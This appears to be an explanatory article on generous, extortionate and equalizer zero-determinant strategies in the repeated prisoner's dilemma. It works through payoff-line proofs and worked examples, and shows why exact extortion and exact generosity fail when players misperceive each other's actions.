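# Generous and extortionate strategies when players misperceive each other's actions

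## What are generous and extortionate strategies, and what does it mean to misperceive an action?

Generous and extortionate strategies are rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that economists and biologists use to study cooperation between self-interested parties. Each rule fixes a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate player takes the larger share of whatever the pair gains over mutual defection, while a generous player bears the larger share of whatever the pair loses relative to full cooperation. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) described the family to which both kinds belong. Its model assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did. Outside the model, people misperceive actions, for example by overlooking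 a favour or taking an accident for an insult, and they respond to what they think happened.

### The game

In a single round, each of two players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma, because a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other.

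The examples below all use T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. These payoffs arise when each cooperator gives up 0.5 so that the other player receives 1.5. Two cooperators each net 1, and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies in evolving populations, calls this type of prisoner's dilemma a donation game. The two players' payoffs in any round add up to the number of players who cooperated.

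When the game is repeated, a player can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The discount factor δ measures how much the next round counts relative to the present one. It can also be interpreted as the probability that there will be a next round. Press and Dyson worked with δ = 1, where only the long-run average payoff per round matters.

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. Player X cooperates with probability p1 if both players cooperated in that round, p2 if X cooperated and Y defected, p3 if X defected and Y cooperated, and p4 if both defected. The strategy is written as (p1, p2, p3, p4). Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0), and unconditional defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). Win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, is (1, 0, 0, 1).

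Press and Dyson proved that such a short memory does not put player X at a disadvantage, even against an opponent Y who remembers the last thousand rounds, because for any long-memory strategy of Y there is a shorter-memory one that gives X exactly the same score.

### The payoff line

Write s_X and s_Y for the players' average payoffs per round. Press and Dyson showed that X can choose four probabilities that force

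s_X − κ = χ(s_Y − κ)

against every opponent. They called these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, because their proof makes a certain determinant vanish. The baseline payoff κ is the point at which the line gives both players the same, and also what the strategy earns against itself. The slope χ tells how much X's payoff moves when Y's moves by one unit.

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, prove the result without determinants, by an argument that goes back to the mathematician Ethan Akin. Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the long-run shares of rounds that end in the four outcomes, in the order of X's probabilities. X cooperates in a share v1 + v2 of all rounds. The same share is also p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4, since that sum counts X's cooperation by what happened one round earlier. Subtracting one from the other gives

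(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

Y's rule does not appear in this equation, so Y can change the shares but the sum is always zero. X picks the probabilities so that, for each outcome, the coefficient equals φ[(X's payoff − κ) − χ(Y's payoff − κ)], where φ is a positive scaling number. The sum then becomes φ[(s_X − κ) − χ(s_Y − κ)] = 0, which is the payoff line.

With the example payoffs, the recipe reads:

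- p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(1 − κ)
- p2 = 1 − φ[χ(1.5 − κ) + 0.5 + κ]
- p3 = φ[1.5 − κ + χ(0.5 + κ)]
- p4 = φ(χ − 1)κ

All four values, p1 through p4, must be probabilities. For a slope above 1, p4 would be negative if κ were below 0, and p1 would exceed 1 if κ were above 1. The baseline κ must therefore lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Extortionate strategies set κ at the lower end of that range, and generous strategies set it at the upper end.

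An **extortionate** strategy has κ = P and χ > 1. With χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, the recipe gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0). If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates in 60% of them and earns 1.2 on average, while Y earns 0.4. If Y defects in every round, X soon stops cooperating for good, since p4 = 0, and both earn nothing. X never ends up behind, because on this line Y could be ahead only if both payoffs were negative, and in the example game the two payoffs never add up to less than zero.

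Y still does best by always cooperating, since no other strategy earns Y more than 0.4. X must leave Y some reward for cooperating, which also limits how much X can demand. In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) use the extortioner (0.86, 0.77, 0.09, 0), which has slope 15, in the same game. Against a full cooperator it earns about 1.30, hardly more than the 1.2 available at slope 3, while Y's reward for cooperating falls from 0.4 to about 0.09.

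A **generous** strategy has κ = R and χ > 1. The same slope and scaling give (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2). If Y always cooperates, both players earn 1. If Y always defects, X still cooperates in 40% of rounds, so X averages −0.2 and Y averages 0.6. Compared with full cooperation, X loses 1.2 and Y loses 0.4. X can never earn more than Y, because on this line that would require both payoffs to exceed 1, and they never add up to more than 2.

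These two strategies have the same slope, even though generosity and extortion look like opposites. Under either one, if Y switches from constant defection to constant cooperation, Y's payoff rises by 0.4 and X's by 1.2. The strategies differ in where the two players' payoffs are equal, which happens only when both get nothing if X is extortionate, and only when both get the full reward if X is generous.

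An **equalizer** is the limit of an infinitely steep line, where Y's payoff stays at κ and only X's varies. Mamiya and Ichinose give the example (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3), which holds Y's payoff at 0.5. X's own payoff is about 1.17 if Y always cooperates and about −0.17 if Y always defects. Press and Dyson found that X can set Y's payoff anywhere from P to R but cannot set X's own. Other researchers, including Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, had already found equalizers in the 1990s, but not the rest of the family.

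Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, where the baseline cancels out of the equation and leaves s_X = s_Y. In the long run, a player using it always earns the same payoff as the opponent, but that payoff isn't fixed, so both may earn 1 or both may earn 0.

| Strategy | κ | χ | (p1, p2, p3, p4) | X and Y earn, if Y always cooperates | X and Y earn, if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0 | 3 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 |
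| Generous | 1 | 3 | (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0.6 |
| Equalizer | 0.5 | infinite | (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 1.17 and 0.5 | −0.17 and 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | any | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Unconditional strategies, which cooperate with the same probability after every outcome, also enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. For example, always defecting enforces s_X + 3s_Y = 0 in the example game. Mamiya and Ichinose show that, without errors, ZD and unconditional strategies are the only memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relation. However, an unconditional player's line slopes downwards, so X's payoff falls as Y's rises. An extortioner's line slopes upwards, so the two payoffs rise together, and this is why an opponent who only wants a higher payoff ends up cooperating.

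A software fault contributed to the discovery. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, an online exchange about the paper, Press and Dyson (2012) recount that Press had written a program to search for evolutionarily stable memory-one strategies. It kept crashing at different points, which all turned out to lie on one plane. The program relied on a player's strategy affecting that player's own score, which it does not do against an equalizer.

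### Seeing the wrong action

In *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commentary published alongside the original paper, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) ran a round-robin tournament. A generous ZD strategy got the highest total score, while an extortionate one won many of its pairings but scored poorly overall. Stewart and Plotkin also asked how ZD strategies would fare in a noisy game. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) took up that question in *Extortion under Uncertainty* and built the model that most later work uses.

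In that model, players don't see each other's actions, but each receives a private signal that is either good (g) or bad (b). The signal should be good if the other player cooperated and bad if they defected, but sometimes it is wrong. Players know their own action and the signal they received, but not whether that signal was correct or what signal the other player received. Game theorists call this imperfect private monitoring. The four probabilities of a memory-one strategy are now conditioned on X's own action and signal: p1 applies after X cooperated and received a good signal, p2 after X cooperated and received a bad one, p3 after X defected and received a good one, and p4 after X defected and received a bad one.

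Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, write ε for the probability that one particular player errs while the other does not, and ξ for the probability that both err. Neither errs with probability 1 − 2ε − ξ, which they assume to be above one half. The observation error rate of either player is then

η = ε + ξ.

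Having separate parameters ε and ξ allows the two players' errors to be correlated. Suppose each player misreads a round with probability η = 0.1. If the errors are independent, both players misread the same round with probability ξ = 0.01, and each misreads alone with probability ε = 0.09. If every error has a cause that misleads both players, such as a mail server losing messages in both directions, ξ is 0.1 and ε is zero. The model also assumes that a player is as likely to mistake cooperation for defection as defection for cooperation.

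If players could infer the other's action from their own payoff, they would not need a signal. Hao and colleagues therefore let a player's realized payoff depend only on that player's own action and signal. For instance, a cooperator receives R after a good signal and S after a bad one, whatever the other player actually did. When both players cooperate, the expected payoff for each is then R(1 − η) + Sη, and the expected payoffs for the other outcomes are similar averages.

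Papers differ on what to hold constant as η rises. Mamiya and Ichinose fixed the raw payoffs at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, so the range of expected payoffs shrinks with noise, and the expected game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at η = 1/3. Mamiya and colleagues fixed the expected payoffs at those four numbers and adjusted the raw ones to match. At η = 0.1, a cooperator then gains 1.1875 on a good signal and loses 0.6875 on a bad one, which averages to 1 when the partner has cooperated. The second convention separates the effect of misreading from that of playing for different stakes, and the example game uses it from here on. Error thresholds under the two conventions are not comparable.

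Misperceiving an action differs from failing to carry one out. Hao and colleagues illustrate misperception with someone who claims to have been too busy to help. The claim may be true or false, and the listener has to judge which. A failure to carry out an intended action is called an implementation error, or "trembling hand". For example, a flatmate means to pay a shared bill but types the wrong account number. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied these errors in the laboratory with a computerized game that sometimes replaced the action a subject had intended.

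Implementation errors and misperceptions differ in what the players know afterwards. If one flatmate fails to pay the bill by mistake, both can agree that it is unpaid, provided they otherwise observe accurately. The one who slipped may even notice and make amends. After a misperception, the two players hold different histories. Suppose both cooperate and X receives a bad signal. X believes that Y has just exploited X, Y believes that both cooperated, and neither can find out that they disagree. Hao and colleagues regard perception errors as the harder case, and say that their analysis extends easily to implementation errors.

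Even rare mistakes can greatly reduce the players' payoffs. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate until X misreads one of Y's cooperative moves as a defection. In the next round X defects while Y cooperates. In the round after that, each copies the other's last move, so Y defects and X cooperates. They keep alternating like this until a second misreading leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that for any independent error probability above zero and below one half, the players' long-run average payoff is (R + P + S + T)/4, the same as if both chose at random. In the example game that is 0.5, half of what they earn without errors. Misperceiving a move and making the wrong move have the same effect on tit-for-tat, because in both cases the player does the opposite of what the opponent last did. A ZD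 strategy usually depends on the player's own last move as well, so the two kinds of error affect it differently.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether generous and extortionate strategies are stable under misperception involves at least three questions, and a strategy can pass one test of stability but fail another even when players perceive every action correctly.

One question is whether a player, X, can still enforce a payoff line when players misperceive each other's actions. Enforcing a line means holding it against every possible opponent, including a spiteful or foolish one. Hilbe and colleagues stress that this requires no assumption about what the opponent wants, whereas the older "folk theorems" of game theory rely on opponents who respond to threats because they want a higher payoff. X can still enforce a line with a good deal of noise, but not at the exact baselines that define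 extortion and generosity.

Another test is whether the strategy is a best reply to itself, meaning that when both players use it, neither gains by switching alone (a Nash equilibrium). Without errors, the extortioner from the table fails this test, even though its line holds exactly. Two such players each earn zero, and either could get 0.4 by switching to unconditional cooperation. The generous strategy passes because an opponent can never earn more than 1 against it, and a second generous player earns exactly 1. An equalizer passes trivially, because Y's payoff is the same whatever Y does, so every strategy is a best reply.

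The remaining sense concerns populations, in which players imitate or inherit strategies that earn more. In the online exchange about the original paper, Sigmund and Nowak objected to its phrase "evolutionary opponent" because the opponents that Press and Dyson had in mind adapt as individuals, whereas a strategy that succeeds in a population becomes common and so has to play against copies of itself. Hilbe and colleagues describe an exact version of this test that Stewart and Plotkin introduced later. In a population of N players, an established strategy is robust if no single newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of eventually replacing it, which is the chance a newcomer would have if payoffs made no difference.

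Defection can still spread when the generous strategy is a best reply to itself. In a population of generous players without errors, unconditional cooperators earn 1, the same as everyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards. A rare defector earns 0.6 against each generous player but 1.5 against each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, a defector earns more than 1 on average and defection starts to spread.

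## How can a player enforce a payoff line on the basis of wrong observations?

A player X who misreads some of opponent Y's moves still responds to them, but less reliably. If X knows how often it misreads them, it can calculate its average response to each of Y's actual moves. X can then choose p1 to p4 so that this average response enforces a payoff line.

### The effective strategy

Suppose both players cooperated in the last round. With probability 1 − η, X received a good signal and now cooperates with probability p1. With probability η, X received a bad signal and now cooperates with probability p2. Overall, X cooperates with probability (1 − η)p1 + ηp2. The same reasoning gives one probability for each outcome:

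- e1 = (1 − η)p1 + ηp2, after both cooperated
- e2 = ηp1 + (1 − η)p2, after X cooperated and Y defected
- e3 = (1 − η)p3 + ηp4, after X defected and Y cooperated
- e4 = ηp3 + (1 − η)p4, after both defected

These four numbers are X's effective strategy. At an error rate of 0.1, the extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) has the effective strategy (0.77, 0.53, 0.27, 0.03), and tit-for-tat has (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). An unconditional strategy stays the same because the two numbers being averaged are equal.

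Errors mix p1 only with p2, and p3 only with p4, because X always knows its own last move. Within each pair the sum stays the same and the gap shrinks:

e1 − e2 = (1 − 2η)(p1 − p2).

The gap between e3 and e4 shrinks by the same factor. Noise therefore limits how differently X can respond to cooperation and defection. At η = 0.1, X's probability of cooperating can be at most 80 percentage points higher after Y's cooperation than after Y's defection, whatever the values of p1 and p2. All possible effective strategies form a four-dimensional cube, and the ones X can still carry out fill a share (1 − 2η)² of it. That share is 64% at η = 0.1, 36% at η = 0.2, and zero at η = 0.5, where the signal carries no information.

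Within those limits X can compensate by overreacting to the signals. To obtain a desired effective strategy, X solves the equations backwards:

- p1 = [(1 − η)e1 − ηe2] / (1 − 2η)
- p2 = [(1 − η)e2 − ηe1] / (1 − 2η)

The formulas for p3 and p4 are the same, with e3 and e4 in place of e1 and e2. X can carry out the plan if p1, p2, p3 and p4 all lie between 0 and 1.

### Why X's cooperation cannot drift

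The proof of the payoff line for games without errors counted X's cooperation in two ways. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) follows the count round by round, which makes it easy to see what the proof requires. Later authors call the result Akin's lemma, although Akin credits it and its proof to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

Let w(n) be the probability that X cooperates in round n, and let v1(n), v2(n), v3(n) and v4(n) be the probabilities of the four outcomes in that round. As before, w(n) = v1(n) + v2(n). X's next move now follows the effective strategy, so subtracting w(n) from w(n + 1) gives

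w(n + 1) − w(n) = (e1 − 1)v1(n) + (e2 − 1)v2(n) + e3v3(n) + e4v4(n).

Now add up this equation over the first N rounds. On the left, every term cancels except w(N + 1) − w(1). That difference lies between −1 and 1, because both terms are probabilities. Dividing by N makes it vanish as the game goes on, so the long-run shares of the four outcomes satisfy

(e1 − 1)v1 + (e2 − 1)v2 + e3v3 + e4v4 = 0.

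In Akin's version of the proof, players see each other's moves correctly, so p1 to p4 replace e1 to e4 and the rest of the proof is the same.

Every memory-one player, except one who always repeats their own last move, imposes some relation of this kind on the outcomes, though it need not involve payoffs. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists the relations for all sixteen memory-one strategies that never randomize, in a game without errors. For example, a tit-for-tat player exploits the opponent exactly as often as the opponent exploits them, and a win-stay lose-shift player is exploited exactly as often as both players defect.

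X turns a relation between outcomes into one between payoffs by the same method as in the game without errors. The method now gives e1 to e4, and X must then calculate p1 to p4 from them.

To enforce a line with slope 3 and a baseline of 0.5, halfway between the extortionate and generous baselines, X can use the recipe with φ = 0.1. In the example game, this gives the effective strategy (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1). At an error rate of 0.1, X achieves it by playing (0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625). Because one signal in ten is wrong, X has to cooperate more often after a good signal, and less often after a bad one, than the effective strategy specifies. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 80% of rounds, and X and Y earn 1.1 and 0.7. If Y always defects, X cooperates in 20% of rounds, and they earn −0.1 and 0.3. Both pairs of payoffs lie on the line s_X − 0.5 = 3(s_Y − 0.5).

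An X who ignores the errors can still enforce a line in this game, but it will be a different line. At the same error rate, the unadjusted extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) enforces a slope of about 5.7 instead of 3. The errors make X reward cooperation less reliably, so Y gains only 0.22 by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation, instead of the 0.4 it would gain without errors.

### What X needs to know about Y

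Y's strategy does not appear in the proof. Y may remember the whole game, including private signals that X never saw, and may change plans halfway through. This affects how often each outcome occurs, but X's next move still depends on the current outcome through e1 to e4.

For the same reason, Y's error rate does not affect the line. Suppose X plays the adjusted strategy above, and Y cooperates after every good signal and after half of the bad ones. If Y sees X's moves correctly, X earns 0.93 and Y earns 0.64. If Y misreads 30% of them, the payoffs fall to 0.84 and 0.61, which is another point on the same line.

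This comparison keeps Y's expected payoffs the same. If the raw payoffs stay fixed instead, more misreading by Y also changes what Y earns on average from each outcome. X then needs to know Y's error rate to convert the relation between outcomes into one between payoffs, but not to control the outcomes.

X can also enforce the line when the players' errors are correlated. If a faulty mail server makes both players misread each other at once, their next moves become correlated, which can change where on the line they end up. But X still misreads a tenth of Y's moves, and only that rate enters the effective strategy. The proof also works if X mistakes cooperation for defection at a different rate than defection for cooperation. X would then use one rate in e1 and e3 and the other in e2 and e4.

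However, X can enforce the line only if Y cannot predict X's errors. Suppose Y knew in advance which rounds X would misread, defected in those rounds and cooperated in the rest. X would receive only good signals and would cooperate in 87.5% of rounds. Y would earn about 0.86, although no point on the line gives Y more than 0.7. The published models assume that the chance of an error depends only on the moves in the current round, which rules out such prediction.

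### How closely the payoffs follow the line

The proof also shows how quickly average payoffs approach the line. X's probability of cooperating can change by at most 1 in total, so the expected deviations from the line, summed over any number of rounds, can't exceed 1/φ. For the adjusted strategy above, this limit is 10 units of payoff, so after a thousand rounds the expected deviation averages at most 0.01 per round. In a single game, luck adds further deviations, but their total typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so their average per round also becomes negligible.

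In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, Ueda (2026) derives such a bound for games with any number of players and actions, assuming that players observe actions correctly. Ueda wanted to avoid assuming that each player's average payoff converges to a limit, because against some opponents it doesn't. In Ueda's example, X plays tit-for-tat while Y alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, each twice as long as the whole game before it. The share of rounds in which Y has cooperated keeps swinging between about one quarter and three quarters, and so the average payoffs keep swinging too. Even so, the two players' expected total payoffs in this game never differ by more than 2.

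Akin's sum stays between −1 and 1 whether or not the limit exists, and Akin allows for averages that never converge, although Ueda describes the result as depending on the limit's existence. Ueda adds an explicit guarantee about payoffs and a way to compare strategies that enforce the same line. For example, (0.875, 0.125, 0.875, 0.125) also enforces slope 3 and baseline 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1, but it has φ = 0.2, so its accumulated deviation is at most 5 instead of 10. Ueda checked the bound by simulating an equalizer against an opponent who moved at random. Averaged over a million runs, the accumulated deviation was consistent with the theoretical limit of 3.

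If players discount the future, the average always exists, but X's first move has a lasting effect on it. Let p0 be the probability that X cooperates in the first round. That round has weight 1 − δ in the discounted average, so the first coefficient, e1 − 1, becomes

δe1 + (1 − δ)p0 − 1,

and the other three change in the same way. Mamiya and Ichinose, in *Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games*, derived these conditions in 2020. With δ = 1 the first move drops out and the earlier coefficients return.

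### The determinant and the expected payoffs

Hao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by extending Press and Dyson's determinant. They began with the probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next. Noise complicates these, because each outcome can produce four combinations of signals. For instance, the probability that mutual cooperation leads to a round in which X cooperates and Y defects is

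p1[(1 − 2ε − ξ)(1 − q1) + ε(1 − q2)] + p2[ε(1 − q1) + ξ(1 − q2)],

where q1 to q4 are Y's probabilities. Multiplied out, this gives four terms, for the cases in which neither player errs, only Y errs, only X errs, and both err.

These probabilities form a table with four rows and four columns. Players' average payoffs can be written as ratios of determinants built from it. Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so Hao and colleagues added the column for mutual cooperation to the column in which only X cooperates. The result is the total probability that X cooperates next. Y's strategy cancels out, and ε and ξ appear only as the sum η. A similar step gives a column that depends only on Y's strategy:

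| Last outcome (X, Y) | X's column | Y's column | Payoff column |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | (1 − η)p1 + ηp2 − 1 | (1 − η)q1 + ηq2 − 1 | αR_E + βR_E + γ |
| C, D | ηp1 + (1 − η)p2 − 1 | (1 − η)q3 + ηq4 | αS_E + βT_E + γ |
| D, C | (1 − η)p3 + ηp4 | ηq1 + (1 − η)q2 − 1 | αT_E + βS_E + γ |
| D, D | ηp3 + (1 − η)p4 | ηq3 + (1 − η)q4 | αP_E + βP_E + γ |

The determinant has one more column, which contains both players' strategies and is the only place where ε and ξ appear separately. X's column consists of the four coefficients from the averaging argument. If X makes it equal to the payoff column, row by row, the determinant has two identical columns and must be zero. That forces

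αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

X therefore has to solve four equations, one for each row of the table, in which the entry in X's column equals the entry in the payoff column. In terms of the slope and baseline, α = φ, β = −φχ and γ = φκ(χ − 1).

The subscript E marks the expected payoff from each outcome, averaged over the possible signals:

- R_E = (1 − η)R + ηS
- S_E = (1 − η)S + ηR
- T_E = (1 − η)T + ηP
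- P_E = (1 − η)P + ηT

If the raw payoffs are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, an error rate of 0.1 gives average payoffs of T_E = 1.35, R_E = 0.85, P_E = 0.15 and S_E = −0.35. Mutual defection yields 0.15 on average instead of 0, because a defector who wrongly receives a good signal gets the payoff T. The example game instead fixes the four averages.

Averages are enough for X to enforce a payoff line as long as each outcome has a fixed average payoff that Y cannot change. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, studied a game in which Y can change it. Each player has a private "thought", either cooperative or uncooperative, and loses some payoff whenever their action contradicts it. X sees Y's actions but not Y's thoughts, so Y can earn different amounts from rounds that look the same to X. Liu and colleagues prove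 that X cannot enforce an exact line in this game. X can still keep a combination of the payoffs above or below a chosen value when the losses from the two kinds of contradiction differ enough. Y's unseen choices therefore weaken X's control more than random errors that occur at a known rate.

Unlike the averaging argument, the determinant formula assumes that Y remembers only one round. It also fails if the long-run outcome depends on how the game began, because the ratio of determinants is then undefined. But it gives both players' payoffs for any pair of memory-one strategies, and it suggests a way to look for other strategies that enforce payoff lines.

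### Can any other strategy enforce a line?

A determinant is zero whenever some combination of its columns, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Two identical columns are one example. Mamiya and Ichinose searched for all such combinations under observation errors. They required the combination to hold for every possible q1 to q4, so the terms multiplying each of Y's probabilities have to cancel. Apart from a case in which the signals are pure chance and the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma, this left two kinds of solution: the ZD strategies given by the four equations, and the unconditional strategies, with p1 = p2 = p3 = p4. An unconditional X enforces a line because both payoffs then depend only on how often Y cooperates.

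Mamiya and Ichinose also tested individual strategies numerically. For each of X's strategies, they drew 1,000 memory-one opponents at random, added one who always cooperates and one who always defects, and plotted the two players' average payoffs. They kept the raw payoffs at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5.

At an error rate of 0.1, the strategy (0.926875, 0.818125, 0.111875, 0.003125) kept the payoffs against all the opponents on a line with slope 15 and baseline 0.25. At 0.2, (1, 0.86, 0.14, 0) produced the same slope with a baseline of 0.5. Equalizer strategies held Y's payoff at 0.5 at both error rates, using (0.8, 0.365, 0.635, 0.2) at 0.1 and (0.99, 0.74, 0.26, 0.01) at 0.2. With win-stay lose-shift, the payoffs were scattered.

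The plots confirm that the calculated strategies work. Only the algebra supports the claim that no other strategies do, because checking that with plots would require trying every possible strategy for X.

In the example game, the four equations reduce to a simple test of whether a strategy enforces a line. Because R + P = T + S, the payoff entries in the first and fourth rows add up to the same total as those in the second and third. X's column has this property exactly when

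p1 − p2 = p3 − p4.

The condition requires X to respond to the signal equally strongly and in the same direction whether X has just cooperated or defected. It does not include the error rate, which is why the unadjusted extortioner still enforced a line. Win-stay lose-shift fails the condition because a good signal makes its user cooperate after cooperating but defect after defecting.

Tit-for-tat can still enforce a line, but the line no longer equalizes the payoffs. At an error rate of 0.1, a tit-for-tat player earns 1.05 against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 0.85. Against an unconditional defector, the tit-for-tat player earns −0.05 and the defector 0.15. In prisoner's dilemmas where R + P differs from T + S, Mamiya and Ichinose show that tit-for-tat enforces no line once there are errors. For instance, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, the payoffs from games against their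 random opponents no longer fell on a line.

The completeness proof has a gap, because it assumes that the same combination of columns adds up to zero for every opponent. For some strategies, the combination differs between opponents. For example, a player who uses (1, 1, 0.3, 0.6) cooperates forever after cooperating once, and so ends up enforcing the same line as an unconditional cooperator. But the strategy is not unconditional, and it fails the test for a ZD strategy in the example game. The exception is minor, because such a player eventually becomes unconditional, as does anyone who never returns to cooperation after defecting.

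For error rates above zero and below one half, a different argument rules out any further exceptions. Suppose X enforces a payoff line that does not follow from the averaging relation. The shares of the four outcomes must then satisfy two separate equations and add up to 1, which leaves a single line of possible shares. Two points on that line are the shares when Y always cooperates and when Y always defects. If Y chooses by tossing a coin, the shares stay on that line only if X cooperates equally often against a constant cooperator and a constant defector. If Y bases its moves on the previous round, Y can correlate the two players' moves, which also takes the shares off the line unless X's strategy is unconditional.

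In their later paper, Mamiya and Ichinose extended the completeness result to discounted games, where unconditional strategies must also have p0 equal to the other four probabilities. Both versions consider only memory-one strategies for X, so they leave open whether a longer memory would let X enforce more.

For players who see each other's moves correctly, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that if any strategy, however long its memory, can enforce a given relation between expected payoffs, then so can one that looks back a single round. This strategy uses Y's last move and the probability with which X last chose each action. For linear relations in a game like the example, Y's last move is enough. The theorem covers discounted games, and undiscounted ones if the long-run average exists.

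Their proof does not carry over directly to players who misread each other. When X sees Y's moves correctly, X learns nothing more about the last round from a longer record. Under noise, a player who counts good signals over thousands of rounds can estimate Y's rate of cooperation much more accurately than one who remembers only the latest signal. A longer memory might therefore give X more control under noise, even though it gives X no extra control when observations are correct.

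## Can exact extortion or exact generosity survive observation errors?

A player X with a one-round memory can enforce many payoff lines despite errors, but not the exact lines that define extortion and generosity. An exact extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection, and an exactly generous player must never defect after mutual cooperation. When any signal of the opponent's action may be wrong, X can follow either rule only by ignoring the signal, and then X can't respond differently to cooperation and defection.

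### Why extortion fails

To enforce a line, X needs an effective strategy that matches the recipe. After a round in which X defected, the recipe requires

- e3 = φ[(T − κ) + χ(κ − S)], if Y cooperated
- e4 = φ(χ − 1)(κ − P), if Y also defected

where T, R, P and S are the expected payoffs. Extortion sets κ = P, so e4 has to be zero. But e4 is the average ηp3 + (1 − η)p4, and neither part of it can be negative. If η is above zero, p3 and p4 must therefore both be zero, which makes e3 zero as well. The line requires e3 to be φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)], which is positive because T > P > S. No choice of p3 and p4 meets both requirements.

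Changing the scaling number φ does not help. A negative φ would make e3 negative, and φ = 0 describes a player who repeats their own last move forever, which enforces nothing.

An extortioner that has defected must sometimes cooperate after a good signal, which rewards Y for cooperating, since otherwise X would never return to cooperation after a single defection. But errors sometimes produce a good signal after mutual defection, so X also rewards some defections. At an error rate of 0.1, the extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) cooperates after 3% of mutual defections. To offset this, X would have to cooperate less often after defecting and seeing a bad signal, but the probability of doing so, p4, is already zero. Restoring the original effective strategy would require p4 = −0.0375, which is not a valid probability.

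### Why generosity fails

The second proof mirrors the first. After a round in which X cooperated, the recipe requires

- e1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − κ), if Y also cooperated
- e2 = 1 − φ[χ(T − κ) + κ − S], if Y defected

Generosity sets κ = R, so e1 must be 1. Since e1 is an average of p1 and p2, both must be 1, which makes e2 equal to 1 as well. But the line requires e2 to be 1 − φ[χ(T − R) + R − S], which is less than 1, so exact generosity cannot survive observation errors.

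To never punish a cooperator by mistake, a generous player has to forgive every bad signal that follows their own cooperation. They then forgive real defections too, so once they cooperate, they cooperate forever. Correcting the generous strategy (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) for an error rate of 0.1 would require p1 = 1.0375, which is impossible because p1 is a probability.

A player who wants to guarantee equal payoffs faces both problems. When χ = 1, the recipe requires e1 = 1 and e4 = 0 for every baseline, so no one-round strategy can enforce s_X = s_Y under noise. Tit-for-tat therefore no longer equalizes payoffs once there are errors.

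### What the proofs depend on

Both proofs use only the order of the expected payoffs, so they hold in every prisoner's dilemma and for error rates as small as one in a million. But they depend on which mistakes X makes. Extortion fails because X sometimes mistakes a defection for cooperation, and generosity fails because X sometimes mistakes cooperation for a defection.

Exact extortion can survive if, contrary to the standard model, X sometimes overlooks Y's cooperation but never mistakes a defection for cooperation. If X overlooks 10% of Y's cooperative moves, X can play (5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 0), which has exactly the effective strategy of the original extortioner, (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0). Exact generosity can also survive if X sometimes overlooks defections but never mistakes cooperation for defection. If X overlooks 10% of Y's defections, playing (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/6) reproduces the original generous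 strategy.

Implementation errors rule out both exact extortion and exact generosity more directly. If X sometimes makes the wrong move by mistake, X will occasionally cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation, even if X observes every action correctly.

A longer memory doesn't help if players discount the future. Against an opponent who always defects, the payoffs fall on the extortion line only if X never cooperates. Errors can produce any finite sequence of signals, so X would have to defect after every sequence, which makes X an unconditional defector. For the same reason, an exactly generous player would have to be an unconditional cooperator. Without discounting, remembering any fixed number of rounds doesn't help either, because X would have to keep defecting whatever signals filled its memory, and could then never return to cooperation with anyone.

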